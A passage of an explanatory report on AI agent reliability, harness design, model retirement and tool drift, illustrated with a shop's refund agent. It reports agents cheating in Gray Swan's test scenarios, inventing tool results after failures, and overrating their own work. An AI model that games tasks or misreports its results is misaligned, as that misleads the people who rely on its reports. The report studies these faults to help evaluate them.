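| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 47% | 0.74 | 59% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33% | 0.72 | 60% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76% | 0.82 | 82% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 63% | 0.79 | 80% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79% | 0.84 | 81% | 0.86 |

The contrast is partly an effect of the scales. Accuracy can start near zero, but an agent that fails nearly every task can still score high on consistency and often on robustness, so the reliability score starts high and has little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much each shortfall shrank, and by that measure reliability still improved more slowly. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate on GAIA fell to about a quarter, from 87% to 21%, while the shortfall in reliability fell to about half, from 0.31 to 0.16.

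Consistency barely changed as ability grew. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku have the same outcome consistency, 0.84, although Gemini gets most of the tasks right and Haiku gets most of them wrong. Averaged over both tests, the 15 models' consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.85 means that between a sixth and a quarter of tasks had mixed results. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the page for GPT-5.5 show how ability can grow without much change in consistency. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 of 78 runs, compared with 47 for GPT-5.2, but the scores imply that the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five.

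Agents also tend to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The 15 models average 0.84 for consistency in the mix of actions and 0.70 for consistency in the sequence. A refund agent that sometimes reads the policy before it finds the customer's purchase does no harm, but its logs are harder to audit. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

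Rewording the task reduced accuracy more than injecting faults or altering interfaces did. The average score over all 15 models is 0.97 with injected faults, 0.95 with altered interfaces and 0.86 with reworded tasks, so agents lost about 14% of their accuracy to rewording. The gap may be smaller in practice, because few faults reached the agents and GPT-4o may have dropped a detail from some tasks when it rewrote them. Newer models also lose less accuracy from rewording on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 lost none and GPT-5.2 lost 13%.

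Measured calibration on GAIA rose from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.88 for GPT-5.5. But an agent that claims to be certain after every run gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so the score can rise without the agent getting any better at judging whether it succeeded. This may be what happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has an accuracy of 79.2% on GAIA and a calibration of 0.79. GPT-5.5 and the recent Claude models did better, and the paper singles out the recent Claude models as the best calibrated.

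The Brier score has the same weakness. On the airline tasks GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, but it would have scored 0.837 by giving every run the same 79.5% chance of success. Some of the modest rise in overall reliability therefore just reflects higher accuracy.

Agents remained poor at picking out their own failures. Discrimination on GAIA was 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.76 for GPT-5.5 and only 0.57, close to guessing, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the airline tasks it rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. But for most models, setting aside the least confident runs hardly raised the accuracy of the rest, so a shop can't yet rely on most agents to hand their bad refunds to a human.

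Safety improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The test is too small to rule out rare disasters. An agent that commits no severe violations in 78 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 4%.

### How far the results can be trusted

The study used only two sets of tasks, and their results differ. GPT-5.5 is second of the 15 models on the airline tasks but has one of the lowest outcome consistency scores on GAIA, at 0.60. Each test also used only one harness. Changing the harness alone can triple an agent's success rate, so it may well change reliability too. The study did not apply these metrics to products such as Claude Code or Codex. Its safety scores rely on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge the work of much stronger models.

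Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics would have shown the risk of real accidents beforehand. For example, testing with reworded instructions might have shown that Replit's coding agent would not always obey an order to leave the database alone. This is plausible, but they matched metrics to accidents in hindsight and did not test the products involved.

A separate study by Toloka, a company that sells training data, only partly supports the finding on consistency. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* ran 18 models five times each on routine office tasks. The best, GPT-5.5 at maximum effort, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs, and about 60% under the most generous scoring. If those figures are right, most of its failures were on tasks it couldn't do at all, and comparatively few were on tasks it did well in some runs and badly in others.

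### Whether enough ability makes reliability redundant

Accuracy alone isn't enough to determine whether an agent's failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can debug or block, or occur unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain every time. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making the tests harder as agents improve.

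Outcome consistency becomes nearly redundant with accuracy well before an agent is perfect. If an agent's average accuracy is A, its outcome consistency over many runs can't be lower than (2A − 1)². At 80% accuracy that minimum is 0.36, so equally accurate agents can still differ widely in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The severity of the remaining failures is still worth measuring at these levels, since even rare failures can do serious harm.

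In *New Paper*, an essay published with the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures stop mattering in high-stakes unattended work when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. They acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. Neither forecast is based on much data.

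A second objection is that reliability in this sense isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool is bad if it produces the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same path may get stuck when that path is blocked. The reply is that users can drop or reweight the metrics that don't suit their purpose. A shop would probably keep outcome consistency, since customers with the same complaint should get the same refund, but care less about whether the agent takes its steps in the same order.

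### The models of late 2026

Agents' ability has risen sharply since these tests. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

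Whether reliability improved as quickly is unknown. In late November 2026 Princeton still listed the same 15 agents, the newest of them from May, so none of the models in the previous paragraph has a reliability score there. The index can't be used instead, because a single success rate doesn't show whether an agent does well on the same projects every time.

Newer models also raise a problem that the twelve metrics mostly miss, which is whether a reported success is real. An agent that copies the answer from a website counts as correct on GAIA, and if it does so every time, it counts as consistent as well. The security startup Gray Swan tests for cheating directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) covers 25 scenarios, and the share of runs in which agents cheated differs enormously between models:

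| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios and probably don't carry over to ordinary refunds. The ranking still deserves attention, because the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The maker is also a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since the rates for Google's two models differ by a factor of eight. A shop that swapped one for the other would have to reassess how far it could trust the agent's reports.

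## What must be rebuilt when the model changes

A shop that changes the model in its refund agent can keep its tools and refund policy, but other parts of the harness may stop working well. Developers add many of those parts to correct faults they see in one model. The next model may not have the same faults and may have new ones.

### What each part corrects

An engineer at Anthropic wanted Claude to build complete applications from a request of one to four sentences, without human help. The engineer's harness ran three agents: a planner that expanded the request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that tested it. Without the planner, the generator started coding at once and built too little. When the request was for a retro video game maker, the planner specified 16 features, which the generator built in ten stages, or sprints.

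A planner adds cost, and any mistake in its plan spreads to later steps. The engineer therefore told it to describe the product and leave the technical details to the generator. Planning doesn't suit every model either. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, the question set described earlier. One harness made the model write a full plan before it could use any tools. In that harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best score on the harder questions, 86%, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, scored 23% on the easier questions, about 23 points below its best result.

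The evaluator was meant to correct for agents' tendency to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator is also lenient at first, but the engineer found it much easier to make an evaluator strict than to make the generator criticize itself. The evaluator opened each application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and sent the work back if any score fell below a threshold. Its instructions needed several rewrites because early versions found real bugs and then approved the work anyway.

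Running the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as giving the same request to a single agent. Only the harness's game responded to the controls. Each was run once, and the person who built the harness judged the results, so the comparison illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it.

LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, uses a less demanding check. According to *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026), its coding agent often wrote a solution, reread the code and stopped without testing it. The harness now intercepts the agent before it finishes and prompts it to check the work against the task. This adds a round of testing, which matters when a task has a time limit.

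When a long run fills the context window, the harness can summarize the record, which developers call compaction, and let the same agent continue. A context reset instead clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Either method can lose a detail the agent needs later, and resets also add complexity, token use and delay.

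Some harnesses limit the loss by making sure they can retrieve the original content. Manus, a general-purpose agent, may drop the contents of a web page from the context but keeps the page's address, as Ji (2025) explains in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* stores the full record in a log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch any part of it again.

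Progress files help keep an agent from drifting away from its goal. Manus makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task and could lose track of the goal over that many steps, so it keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites the list as it works. Each rewrite uses tokens, but it puts the goal back at the end of the context, where the model is less likely to overlook it. An agent's notes can also be poor. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model in the coding agent Devin wrote notes without being told to and sometimes used more tokens on them than on the problem. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, performance fell because they left out details of the task.

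Retry rules are for agents that get stuck. LangChain's agent sometimes tried ten or more small variations on the same broken fix, so the harness counts the edits to each file and suggests a new approach after a set number. The model can ignore the suggestion, and a fixed limit could interrupt an agent that has good reason to keep editing. Ji recommends leaving failed actions and their error messages in the context, because this makes the model less likely to repeat those actions.

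That advice seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models made more errors when the history contained earlier wrong answers, possibly because an error message identifies a mistake, while the wrong answers in their experiment were not labeled as wrong. For a refund agent, the bigger danger is a payment request that times out after the money has gone through. A second attempt could pay the customer twice, however good the model is.

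### How much the harness alone can change

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. In the second, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000.

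These two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but that can't explain the gap. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 99.9% run used a high reasoning setting, while the model scored no better than 62.7% in the standard harness even at the maximum setting. In the second harness, it still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". On games it solved in both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens in the second.

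OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a similar gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the same two changes, retained reasoning and compaction. Some news coverage then compared Astra's 99.9% in the better harness with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one, and so credited the newer model with progress that came partly from the harness.

LangChain raised its agent's score on 89 coding and technical tasks from 52.8% to 66.5% by tuning the harness while keeping the model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed. The team chose its changes by studying failures on the same tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the harness, and Trivedy attributes the lower score to the lack of similar tuning for Claude.

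### When a remedy becomes a burden

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fault that developers called "context anxiety". It rushed or ended tasks early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition reported in September 2025 that the model's estimates of its remaining space were precise but consistently too low. Reminders at the start of the prompt didn't fix the behavior, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Turning on a context window of one million tokens but letting the model use only 200,000 also worked, because the limit then always seemed far away.

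Compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, since the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still end its work early. Anthropic's engineers therefore used context resets, which start a new agent with an empty window. The new agent didn't have this problem, and the resets became an essential part of the harness.

Then the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and the fault was gone. The resets were no longer needed, and *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight". AI Engineer's *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, reports that the leftover resets added delay and sometimes discarded context that the agent should have kept.

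It is hard to tell which other parts are no longer needed. In the application-building project, the engineer at Anthropic first made drastic cuts to the harness, but the results got worse and the engineer couldn't tell which missing part was responsible. The engineer then removed one part at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out during this work, could write code for more than two hours without sprints, so the engineer removed them but kept the planner, because without it the generator still built too little.

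The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder jobs. When the new harness built a music program, which took about four hours and cost $124, the evaluator found that the record button captured no sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. Similarly, a shop might find that a new model needs no second check on ordinary returns but still makes mistakes when one customer writes about three orders at once.

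In July 2025, Ji wrote that Manus, a common example of constant rebuilding, had rebuilt its framework four times, each time after discovering a better way to manage context. Ji does not attribute any of the rebuilds to a change of model, so they are better evidence that developers were still learning how to build agents than that every new model requires a new harness. Manus chose not to train its own model so that it could improve the product in hours instead of weeks and stay independent of the underlying models. By December, according to *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), the harness had changed again, with new ways to handle long contexts and several agents working together.

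### The models of autumn 2026

The latest models still require adjustments. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists several ways GPT-6 Astra behaves differently from earlier models. It is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop where an older model would have made an assumption and continued. It delegates less work to other agents than some developers may want, and it tends to test small code changes more than necessary. For each behavior, OpenAI supplies text that developers can add to the prompt.

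A model that follows instructions more closely also creates work. Astra does this even with instructions in old files that the harness loads automatically, and an unclear or conflicting line can make it pause early. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit these files. Suppose the shop once told its agent to "confirm with the customer if anything is unclear", and the previous model mostly ignored this. A more obedient model might start asking customers which kettle they mean when their account shows only one.

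Other changes are mechanical. When Astra reasons before answering, it rejects some settings that older models accepted, such as "temperature", which controls randomness. It also supports tool calls through only one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces, so an agent built on the other would need new code before it could issue refunds. Codex can make many of these changes, but someone still has to check that the refunds are correct.

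The Code's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* recommends a broader cleanup, since developers who spent the past year steering weaker models have accumulated instructions that the new one doesn't need. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) describes OpenAI's method for the previous generation, in which developers start with tests on representative tasks, then gradually remove old instructions and restore only the smallest piece that fixes a measured loss. The Anthropic engineer did something close to this, but only a team with such tests can do it.

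It is less clear how long this work takes. The speakers in the AI Engineer talk, who work at Anthropic, estimate that migrating a rigid harness can take weeks or months, but they had a reason to stress the difficulty because they were presenting Anthropic's alternative, Managed Agents. The service separates the log, the loop that calls the model, and the environment where code runs, and gives each a fixed interface so that Anthropic can replace one without rebuilding the others. The customer still has to write the refund policy and decide what the agent should know.

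### When a provider withdraws the model

Developers can postpone a cleanup, but they can't keep using a commercial model after its provider's shutdown date, when requests to it start to fail. Some teams run the old and new models side by side for a while before that date. OpenAI scheduled six older models, including GPT-4, for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a project) that replaced retired models or services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study matched 5,139 commits to official retirements, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two researchers then labeled a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. The others included updates to lists of models and changes that only mentioned a model. Kim used these labels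 to reweight the results and estimated that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

The researchers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as production repairs, meaning fixes to something in use. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some of these projects may have been inactive, and some developers may have fixed a fault without mentioning it. If the sample is representative, about a third of all migrations (40% of the 82% that were late) were made after the shutdown to repair a product in use.

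The 82% may also be somewhat high. Kim could find only commits whose messages named the old model, and the search terms included "deprecated", "shutdown" and an error message that appears when a model no longer exists. A developer who upgraded early to get a better model might write none of those words. But the search would also miss abandoned projects that broke and never recovered.

### How much code changes

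The size of a migration depended heavily on what the application did. The table shows the median number of lines that developers added.

| Type of application | Commits | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 6 |
| Agents and other uses of tools | 506 | 63 |
| Search over stored documents | 307 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned models | 62 | 693 |

Fine-tuned models are at the bottom because the extra training applies to only one base model. When the provider retires that model, the owners have to start again by training another on their own examples.

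These numbers include commits that were not migrations. Among the commits that the researchers verified as migrations, the median number of added lines was seven for prompt-only applications and between 224 and 411 for the other three types. The 63 lines for agents may therefore be much too low, although the verified sample is small.

Lines of code are a crude measure of effort, because a developer can change a model's name in a minute and then spend a week testing whether refunds still work. Most of these developers may not have done such testing, since only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a test suite or evaluation. Many migrations only replaced the model's name, which would have left unchanged any harness written around the old model's faults.

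### Silent failures

A retired model usually causes an obvious error, but software can hide it. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations (8%), the application had failed silently. Programmers often write code that catches errors and returns something harmless so that the product doesn't crash. When the model disappeared, this code returned an empty result, an apology or a canned demonstration. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every dog.

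The equivalent for a refund agent would be telling every customer politely that their request is under review when no one has received it. The shop's systems would show no crash, and the first sign of trouble might be a rise in complaints. Kim recommends that code around model calls fail loudly, because attempts to fail gracefully had hidden outages for weeks.

A replacement model can also cause new errors. In some projects, it rejected a setting that the old model accepted, so changing the model name alone didn't restore service. Projects that routed requests through an intermediate layer, which makes switching models easy, needed smaller fixes. But 70% of the commits in those projects came after the shutdown, about the same share as in projects without such a layer.

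### The effect of notice periods

Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for the models in the study, and an estimated 89% of migrations away from them were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and 13% of migrations away from it were late.

Kim fitted a model in which the odds of a late migration vary with the number of days' notice:

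odds of late migration ∝ (days of notice)^−1.36

Doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^−1.36, or about 0.39, which is a reduction of 61%.

However, much of this pattern depends on the Assistants API. Developers had to rewrite their code to leave it, and they may have planned ahead because the job was so large. Five other OpenAI retirements came with about six to eight months' notice, and their late shares still ranged from 59% to 97%. Across all 13 events for which Kim had a notice period, the correlation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A year's notice is probably better than two months', but the study can't show how much of the difference was due to the notice itself.

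Experience didn't seem to help developers much. In 85 projects that went through at least two model retirements, 73% of migrations were late at the first retirement, and the share was the same at later ones. Fixes came sooner at the later retirements, after a median of 22 days instead of 45.

### Memory written by an earlier model

Agents often keep persistent state, such as notes on a customer's earlier complaints, and a new model usually inherits what the old one wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested whether the new model can use it. They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions on things such as direct facts, changes over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so a model couldn't know them from its training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into memory, then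 answered questions from their own memory and from the other's.

The researchers compared several formats. In one, the model compressed the history into free-form notes. In another, it filled in records with a fixed structure, such as project, deadline and date. The records moved between models with almost no change. Llama answered about 85% of the questions correctly and Qwen about 99%, whichever model had filled them in. The free-form notes gave very different results:

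| Notes written by | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen's accuracy was 13.3 points lower with notes inherited from Llama than with its own, while Llama's rose by 9.9 points when it inherited Qwen's. These results suggest that Qwen wrote better notes, since both models did better with them. This is a simpler explanation than the asymmetry between directions of migration that Goyal and Ray describe. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence, compared with only 65% for Llama's. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help, which suggests that the problem was missing facts rather than unfamiliar wording.

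This is a problem for ordinary upgrades, in which a stronger model usually replaces a weaker one and has to work from the weaker one's notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) shows how much the quality of notes can differ, using two models that played Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillars, and had only reached the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten organized files, including one with lessons from its own failures, and had won three of the game's badges.

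Once the original history is gone, the damage may be permanent. Goyal and Ray tried to repair the inherited notes so that the new model reached at least 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Rewriting the notes without the history failed in all 48 cases. With the history, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never succeeded, because it reached its output limit before finishing. Keeping full histories also creates work, since a shop that stores every customer conversation has to protect that data and delete it on time.

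An agent's search system can also stop finding some stored memories. Many agents find stored text by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent meaning. When Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5% if they recomputed all the embeddings, but only to 47.5% if they recomputed half. The software ran without an error because the old and new lists had the same length, even though their numbers were no longer comparable.

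The study used two small models, now well behind the leading ones, and made-up histories that suited the fixed records unusually well. The records also held more data than the notes, and the models read them differently, so the experiment doesn't show that structure alone made the records portable. Still, the basic problem doesn't depend on the size of the model, because no successor can read a fact that the old model left out of its notes.

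### Whether better models need less harness

If parts of a harness correct a model's faults, developers should need them less as models improve. Developers who build harnesses often agree. Trivedy expects LangChain's loop detection and similar guardrails to become unnecessary, and Anthropic advises developers to keep asking what they can stop doing.

The best evidence for this view comes from coding. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), compares results for Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses. The model solved 76.8% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with a far more elaborate harness. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent.

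*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, running three newer models on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. Between the best and worst harness, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 percentage points, Kimi K3's by 1.7, and the weaker Inkling's by 7.5. Cost still depended on the harness, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one as in another. But the two stronger models solved 96% to 98% of the tasks, so a better harness could have raised their scores only slightly. Also, none of the three harnesses was as elaborate as Anthropic's.

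Newer models also do some of the work that the harness used to do. *Agent Harness Design* compares three models on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, using the same compaction setup. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however many tokens it was allowed to use, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to keep in the summary. The harness still has to trigger the summary, but it needs fewer rules about what to include.

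Starace's experiment is the most direct test of the counter-view, and the results were mixed. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier GAIA questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's three models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on the harness at least as much as the weakest. Opus 4.7 scored 56% on these in the simple loop and 84% with a planner and a reviewer.

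However, the two harnesses with planning had a web search tool, while the simple loop had a web browser, and Opus gained about equally from both harnesses. Better tools may therefore explain much of the 28 points. Starace also turned reasoning off to save money, and a model that reasons before acting might need less help with planning.

Other comparisons differ on the size of the effect. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Dan and colleagues later repaired or discarded 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, so faulty tests may explain part of the gap. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that models rank similarly across harnesses on some benchmarks and very differently on others.

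The only test for customer service is very small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried four harnesses on 15 of the τ-bench shop tasks. Changing the harness altered GPT-4o's result by up to four tasks, but random variation alone could account for about two. A shop can't tell from this whether a newer model would let it simplify its refund agent.

The results are easier to reconcile if a model's need for help depends on how hard the task is for it. A model needs little help from the harness on tasks it can nearly always do, and the number of such tasks grows with each new model. Developers then give agents harder work, where planners and evaluators can be useful again. The engineer at Anthropic similarly concluded that the range of useful harness designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells both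 models and harnesses, but its experience supports it. The same project that dropped sprints for Opus 4.6 also added new instructions for building agents into the finished applications.

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fit the counter-view so easily, because one of the strongest models available gained 37 points from a change of harness. But the new harness mainly stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and it didn't add a planner or an evaluator. A more capable model may need fewer instructions about how to work, but it still can't use information that the harness discards.

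Better models also don't remove the need for parts that limit what an agent may do. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so the harness can hold those actions for approval. The shop could reasonably delete its planner when a new model no longer needs one, but it should be slower to delete the cap on refunds per hour, because its tests of the new model would probably miss a rare but disastrous error.

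## What happens when tools, data and tasks change

An agent can also stop working properly even if its model stays the same. A payment company may change the tool that issues refunds, the shop may add new products, or a manager may shorten the return period. Developers call these changes drift.

### Four kinds of change

A tool's interface, the meaning of its inputs and outputs, the data the agent encounters, and the rules of the task can all change even when the model doesn't. Usually only a change to the interface produces an error message.

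| What changes | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's interface | The refund tool renames "order_id" to "order_number" | An error, if the agent uses the old name |
| The tool's meaning | The refund tool now reads amounts in cents | No error: a request for 40 pays the customer 40 cents |
| The data | The shop starts selling made-to-order furniture | No error: the agent applies the rules for kettles |
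| The rules | The return period falls from 30 days to 14 | No error: the agent may keep paying under the old rule |

An agent can often handle a renamed field without help, because the software sends the current tool definitions with every prompt. It has trouble when the old name remains elsewhere, such as in the shop's instructions or a stored example. The model may also have learned the old name in training. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests for this by renaming tools and returning an error whenever the agent uses an original name.

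The switch to cents is more dangerous, because the payment goes through and returns a confirmation number as usual. A mistake in the other direction could cost much more. Suppose the order tool starts listing prices in cents while the refund tool still takes amounts in dollars. The agent reads the price of the $40 kettle as 4000 and requests a refund of $4,000. If the check that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid uses the same field, it would allow this.

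*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) hides what each tool does, lets the agent work it out, and then changes what the tools do. Agents searched exhaustively even when what they had already worked out indicated the next step.

If the shop changed its refund policy, the agent in the kettle example would find the new one, because it looks up the policy for each request. But if someone had also written the old "30 days" rule into the prompt, the agent would have two conflicting rules and might follow the wrong one.

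### Errors that agents miss

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice that a tool has gone wrong. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for travel booking, trading and similar jobs. In each faulty run, the software introduced one problem: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

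The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without an injected fault, so they probably spotted the wrong value in fewer than 58.8% of the runs that had one. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Telling agents to check each result made no difference, so a shop probably can't solve this by adding another instruction to the prompt.

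A renamed parameter did little lasting harm in this experiment. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. When a tool was missing, agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 39.9% of the time, whereas two fault-free runs agreed 63.3% of the time. But each fault occurred only once before the tool worked normally again, while a real rename would affect every later call. The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were also well behind the leading ones.

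Some agents invent a result when a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases and confidently made up a result in 6% to 26% of the runs with faults. The trouble usually began when the agent accepted bad data when it first saw it, before retrying anything. A second model that checked the agent's work against the tools' actual output reduced the problem.

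*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, attributes silent failures to the whole chain of agent, connecting software and data source, not just the tool. The connecting software might, for example, leave out a note about how much data a search covered. Without that note, an order search in the shop that covered only the past 90 days might return "no orders found" for an older purchase, and the agent could tell the customer that they had never bought anything.

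### How often tools change

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that gives any compatible agent a list of tools, with a description and input fields for each, and carries out the agent's calls. A shop could connect its refund agent to a payment company's MCP server without writing code for every tool, but the payment company could then change the list at any time.

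For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reach 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. In the first week 72.7% responded properly, but by the twelfth only 52.0% did. The researchers blame incompatible updates, but abandoned hobby projects could produce the same errors. A company that pays for a supported service would probably see fewer failures.

They also compared the first and latest published versions of 515 servers. Developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%, or 54.6% in total. These percentages cover each server's whole history, so they aren't yearly rates. Many of the changes were mild. The most common were rewriting a description and adding a tool, neither of which would normally break conventional software, but an agent uses the descriptions to decide what to do.

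### What MCPEvol-Bench found

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on agents by having Claude Opus 4.5 modify the code of 123 servers with 1,272 tools, as a developer might. In each round it made one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding or removing a tool, adding an optional field or rewriting a description. It was supposed to preserve the original functions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions after three and five rounds. A task offered about 26 tools on average and needed four or five tool calls. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, graded from 1 to 10 how well the agent had fulfilled each task.

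| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The percentages are losses in the average grade, so they don't mean that GPT-5.4 failed 13.7% more tasks. Grades varied somewhat between repeated evaluations, and chance could explain much of the small drop for Opus 4.6, but the drops for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are too large for that. Some weaker models' grades didn't drop, but they were lower to begin with.

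Adding tools and changing tool descriptions lowered the grade the most. Adding a tool lowered it by 0.96 points, adding one and adjusting the descriptions of related tools by 0.90, and updating a tool's description by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and removing parameters made almost no difference. These are rough estimates, because when a server had several changes, the researchers divided the loss equally among them.

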